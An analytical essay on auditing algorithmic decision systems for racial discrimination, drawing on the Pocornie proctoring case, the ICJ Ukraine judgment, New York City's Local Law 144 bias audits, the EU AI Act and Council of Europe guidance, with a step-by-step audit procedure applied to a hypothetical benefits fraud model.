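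A Dutch case tested the idea on software. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, took exams during the pandemic with software that used a webcam to check for cheating. The software had trouble detecting her face, and she had to shine a lamp on it, like the students in Ashwini K.P.'s report. Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whose decisions are not binding.

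In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination. It relied on her experience and on research showing that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin. She did not need figures for other Black students, which neither the university nor the supplier had. The university then had to prove that the software had not discriminated.

In October 2023 the Institute decided that the university had done so. It found that records of her examination sessions did not link her difficulties to her skin colour. Another cause, such as a poor internet connection, was possible. The Institute did find, however, that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint.

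The presumption was useful even though Pocornie lost this part of the case, because it brought out records she could not have obtained alone. But one student's records are weak evidence about whether the software worked worse for dark-skinned students in general. An inexpensive paired test could have answered that. Volunteers with different skin tones could have sat in the same room, with the same camera, lighting and connection, while a tester counted how often the software lost each face.

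Deployers can reasonably object that the rule may punish them for obeying data protection law. If the city may not record ethnicity, it can hardly produce a table of flag rates by ethnicity. This objection is strong where there is no lawful way to produce the figures. But DUO had no ethnic data either, and a statistics office produced the figures within a few months. The city could also defend itself with evidence that needs no ethnic data, such as proof that a flag leads only to a request for payslips.

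If the threshold for the presumption were too low, almost any rejected applicant could meet it by citing research on biased algorithms. The Institute's approach seems about right. It required a specific experience that matched the general research, and the two together meant that the university had to answer the claim, but did not require a finding against it.

### Why freer inference did not save Ukraine's claims

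The International Court of Justice also makes allowances for missing evidence, but these helped Ukraine much less than the shift in the burden of proof helped the Roma children. In its 2024 judgment, the Court said that the burden of proof varies with the type of fact, and it let Ukraine rely more freely on inference because Ukraine had no access to Crimea.

The Court normally gives particular weight to reports by international organisations, but it noted that the UN monitors who reported on the killings and disappearances had no access to Crimea either. It acknowledged that Ukraine could not provide more evidence and applied the freer approach, but it was still not convinced that attackers had chosen their victims by ethnicity.

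The claim about police raids shows the limit more clearly. UN reports were enough to prove the disparity, and the claim failed only at the next step, which was explaining it. Freer inference made the disparity easier to prove, but Ukraine still had to answer Russia's explanation, whereas in the Czech case the government had to prove its own.

An auditor of the fraud model could face the same difficulty. Reports from advice centres and a survey of people who appealed might establish that the model flags group B more often. The city could then answer that irregular incomes explain the gap. To test this, the auditor would have to compare people with similar incomes in both groups, which requires the missing ethnic data. The city can therefore win without showing that its explanation is true if the auditor has to disprove it. Requiring the city to prove the explanation would make it need the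 data as much as the auditor does, and so give it a reason to ask the statistics office for them.

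## An audit built on the Convention's definition, step by step

Neither the Committee nor the Court has published a procedure for auditing a model, so an auditor has to assemble one from the treaty, the case law and ordinary statistics. Some steps apply rules that no state disputes, while others are proposals. The auditor should identify the proposed steps in the report, because a deployer who fails one can fairly complain if the auditor presented it as law.

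| Step | What the auditor does | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the right and the people affected | Settled, under Articles 1(1) and 5 |
| 2 | Chooses the adverse outcome to count | Proposal; the treaty requires harm to a right but names no measure |
| 3 | Obtains or estimates the protected attribute | The Committee prefers self-identification; estimating race is a proposal |
| 4 | Estimates the disparity and its uncertainty | The Court accepts reliable statistics; any numerical threshold is a proposal |
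| 5 | Tests the deployer's explanation | An unrelated explanation can defeat a claim; the judges disagree about what counts as one |
| 6 | Tests justification and alternatives | The Committee's position; disputed at the Court |
| 7 | Decides on a remedy and repeats the audit | Articles 2 and 6 require review and redress; the timetable is a proposal |

### Steps 1 to 4: measuring the harm

The first step is easy for the fraud model. The city is a public authority, and the right at stake is social security. The people affected are the 100,000 claimants and anyone who has stopped claiming because they feared their payments would be suspended.

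The auditor should then write down which outcomes to count before seeing any results, so that no one can pick the outcome that gives the answer they want. For the fraud model, the list would start with suspended payments on correct claims, then flag rates and weeks without money.

Suppose the city sends its records to the national statistics office, as the Dutch student-grant agency did, and receives totals for each group. The totals confirm the flag rates of 14 and 8 per cent, and show that 9.8 per cent of claimants in group B and 5.6 per cent in group A were wrongly flagged. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

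Without a statistics office, the auditor might have to infer ethnicity, and should then report a range and the assumption behind it.

### Steps 5 to 7: explaining, justifying and repairing it

The city explains the gap by foreign transfers, and they do account for all of it. The auditor still has to check whether transfers predict irregularities within each group, and where the money goes.

The auditor should carry out step 6 even if the explanation holds, because the Committee still requires a justification. The auditor should recommend requesting payslips, without stopping payments, before recommending the developer's alternative model, which would move some of the wrong flags to group A.

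The city should then repay everyone whose payments it wrongly stopped, whatever their ethnicity, and measure the gap again. A year is a reasonable interval, but the city should repeat the audit sooner if it changes the inputs, the cut-off or the letter it sends.

The model's earlier flags can distort repeat audits. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36* (2020), on racial profiling by police, describes a similar feedback loop. Police make more arrests where they patrol most, and a model trained on those arrests directs them back to the same streets. The fraud model could create the same kind of loop, because caseworkers find irregularities mainly in the files it flags. If the developer retrains it on those findings, group B's recorded rate of irregularities may rise without any change in behaviour. The city can guard against this by checking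 a random sample of unflagged claims each year, provided the sample is large enough to compare the groups.

### Two findings on the same evidence

On a strict reading of the Court's test, the inquiry ends if the effect has a genuine cause unrelated to ethnic origin. Under the Committee's test, the auditor must also consider whether the effect is justified. The auditor should report a finding under each test, because neither body has general authority to overrule the other's reading.

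| What the auditor can show | Strict reading of the Court's test | The Committee's test |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers explain the gap; most go to shops and landlords | No racial discrimination | Racial discrimination, since payslip requests would do nearly as well |
| Transfers explain the gap; most go to family in the country of origin | Open: the Court might treat transfers like language or like citizenship | Racial discrimination, for the same reason |
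| The gap is certain, but nobody can trace its source | Probably racial discrimination, if the city must prove its explanation | Racial discrimination, unless the city justifies the impact |
| No ethnic data; the possible range includes zero | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

The first row doesn't give a single answer. A city that receives such a report will quote the Court, and a claimants' group will quote the Committee. Reporting both readings is still better than silently picking one, because both sides can see that they disagree about the law and not about the figures. The practical advice is also the same in the first three rows, which is to ask for the payslips before stopping the money.

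### When the auditor cannot tell

An audit needs "cannot be determined" as a separate verdict, because readers will take "no bias found" to mean that the model is fair. When this verdict is used, the audit report should name what is missing, whether that is ethnic data, access to the model or evidence of what an alternative would cost.

At present, the claimant usually suffers from the uncertainty, since payments keep stopping while the doubt remains. A better rule would place the burden on whoever could have removed the doubt. If the city had a lawful way to get the figures and didn't use it, a court or regulator should presume a disparity and make the city rebut it. A developer that withheld its tests should face the same presumption. If the law blocked every route to the data, the national state should pay for the missing study and change the law.

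This proposal goes further than the leeway the Court gave Ukraine to rely on inference. The Council of Europe's 2026 recommendation on equality and AI comes closer to it, because it links a shift in the burden of proof to a failure to disclose information that the law required.

Some doubt is unavoidable, because no statistics office can produce a precise flag rate for a Roma community with 50 claimants. A city that had to switch off its model for every group too small to measure could never use one. Doubt should therefore lead to a modest restriction on how the city uses the flag. If a flag leads only to a request for documents until the evidence improves, the city keeps most of the model's benefit and an undetected disparity does much less damage.

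### What UN and European texts ask for

General Recommendation 36 is the Committee's most detailed text on AI. Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, calls it the first document by an international human rights body to deal thoroughly with algorithmic profiling by police. The Committee says AI could deepen racism in access to social services, but limits the recommendation to law enforcement. An auditor can cite it against a benefits office only by analogy, unless the office's fraud investigators have police powers.

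Many of its demands match the steps above. States should involve the affected groups in assessing a system's discriminatory effects, before buying it if possible and throughout its use. They should let researchers and civil society examine the code. Independent bodies should check public systems against "criteria developed in conformity with the Convention", and companies should accept third-party audits. If the risk of discrimination is high, states should avoid the technology. The Committee does not spell out these criteria, however, and writing them is the hardest part of the work.

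It is also stricter than the Committee's earlier texts in two places. In 1993 the Committee looked for an "unjustifiable" disparate impact, but here it asks states to make organisations avoid "disparate or disproportionate impact" without that qualification. It also defines racial profiling as police reliance on race "to any degree", with no exception for objective reasons. Moeckli objects that this would cover officers who look for a suspect of a particular skin colour because witnesses described one. The objection is sound for descriptions of a known suspect but weaker for predictive models, which put people under suspicion before there is any evidence about them.

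The Council of Europe's recommendation, which its Committee of Ministers adopted on 4 March 2026, covers both public services and private companies. Governments should start developing standards for discrimination audits (paragraph 20.3) and "strongly encourage" developers and deployers to carry out the audits. They should also require impact assessments before deployment and at intervals afterwards. They need only "consider" giving equality bodies a right to test systems (paragraph 19). This wording gives governments wide discretion, and systems that directly concern national security fall outside the recommendation. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the follow-up planned for its current mandate, which runs to 2027, is a compilation of promising practices or tools. An agreed audit standard therefore probably won't come soon.

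According to the preamble, a system can comply with every law on AI and still discriminate. For example, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. This assessment is useful for steps 1 and 2, and it creates a record from before any dispute, but the city could complete it without calculating any flag rates, so it does not measure the system's effect.

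The duty also does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus is now in force and has moved the obligations for high-risk uses such as public benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 27. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus also gives deployers "greater allowances" in these assessments. More helpfully for auditors, it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

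### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people who score above the median. The law sets no pass mark and requires no action on the results.

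Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people. Two employers can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

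Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

The audits that employers did publish have serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. In 83 per cent, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and 45 per cent of the most selected group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, above the four-fifths mark. But if 50 more applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per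 cent of the ratios would have been below four-fifths. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

Some audits used little data about real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

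The median creates another problem, because nobody loses a payment for scoring just above it. If the city used the median to audit its fraud model, the ratio between the groups would be about 1.3 instead of 1.75, on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner,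 more staff and a new research division, and predicts more aggressive enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### What a Convention audit would add and what it would make harder

A New York audit stops after step 4, so the employer never has to explain a disparity, consider another tool or compensate anyone. An audit under the Convention would include those steps, and it would count people's outcomes at the cut-off the deployer actually uses.

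An audit under the Convention would also cover more groups, because it could not leave a group out for being small. Local Law 144 uses federal racial categories and lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so Native Hawaiians and American Indians are often missing from the results.

A Convention audit is slower, more expensive and much more dependent on judgment than a New York audit. A New York auditor needs only a table of applicants and a calculator, while a Convention auditor needs access to the model, the deployer's case files, ethnic data and someone who can assess proportionality. Even then, two competent auditors could disagree about step 6, and regulators would find the reports harder to compare. Deployers would also have an even stronger reason to avoid an audit, since a finding of racial discrimination is worse for them than a low ratio,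 so a voluntary version would attract mainly organisations with little to hide.

### Who answers for the result

In the fraud example, the developer chose foreign transfers as an input. The city decided that payments would stop before anyone checked the file. The national parliament decided whether anyone could lawfully collect ethnic data. Each can truthfully say that the harm would have been smaller if another had acted differently.

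International law is clear only that the state is responsible for the city's conduct. The most workable rule for claimants is to hold the city responsible first. The city made the decision, claimants know where to find it, and they should not have to work out whether the fault lay in the training data or the cut-off. The city can then recover its losses from the developer if the contract allows.

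That makes the contract very important. In General Recommendation 36, the Committee asks for procurement policies with mandatory terms against racial discrimination. For a model like this, the terms should give the city's auditor access to the inputs and earlier test results, and require the developer to report every change to the model. A small city may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a good reason for national law to require them.

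New York's Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most of them lease their tools from vendors that hold the model and the training data, so employers and their auditors struggle to get what they need. The Council of Europe suggests that states may consider strict liability for both developers and deployers. Claimants would then not have to prove fault, but a developer could be held liable for a disparity that came entirely from the deploying city's decision to suspend first and check later. It would be fairer to make each party liable for what it controlled and to presume against whichever one withheld its records.

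### Vague thresholds, gaming and paid auditors

Deployers can reasonably complain that the Convention sets no threshold for an unacceptable disparity. A fixed threshold would be more predictable, but organisations would aim for it. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, yet Wright and colleagues found that nearly all published impact ratios were above four-fifths. They suspect this is partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

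A sensible compromise is to set a numerical threshold for when the deployer must explain a gap, but not for the final finding. A regulator could require an explanation whenever the plausible range for the gap excludes zero and the gap affects more than a stated number of people. Deployers would know when they had to explain a gap, though they still could not be sure of the final finding.

Gaming an audit is easier to prevent than vagueness. New York employers have replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which removes the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and registration of an audit before an employer uses the tool. For a Convention audit, the regulator should also receive the list of outcomes before the auditor sees the data, and the auditor should cover every decision from a fixed period. Because a deployer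 could still claim that its model is only advisory, the audit should apply to any score that officials see before they decide.

The hardest problem is that employers choose and pay their auditors. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer can still choose someone else next year. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which it had failed one. Employers may not publish failures, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their audits with outside lawyers. That may help them find and fix faults, but after the ruling on Workday's bias tests, it may also keep the first set of results from applicants.

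A regulator could assign auditors from a licensed list and pay them from a levy on deployers. Equality bodies could also do the testing themselves. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market regulator to organise tests of a high-risk system if its documents are not enough. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains how they can use the Act. Both options cost public money. The Council of Europe asks governments to give equality bodies the staff, technical support and independence they need, and without those, a right to test a model would be of little use.
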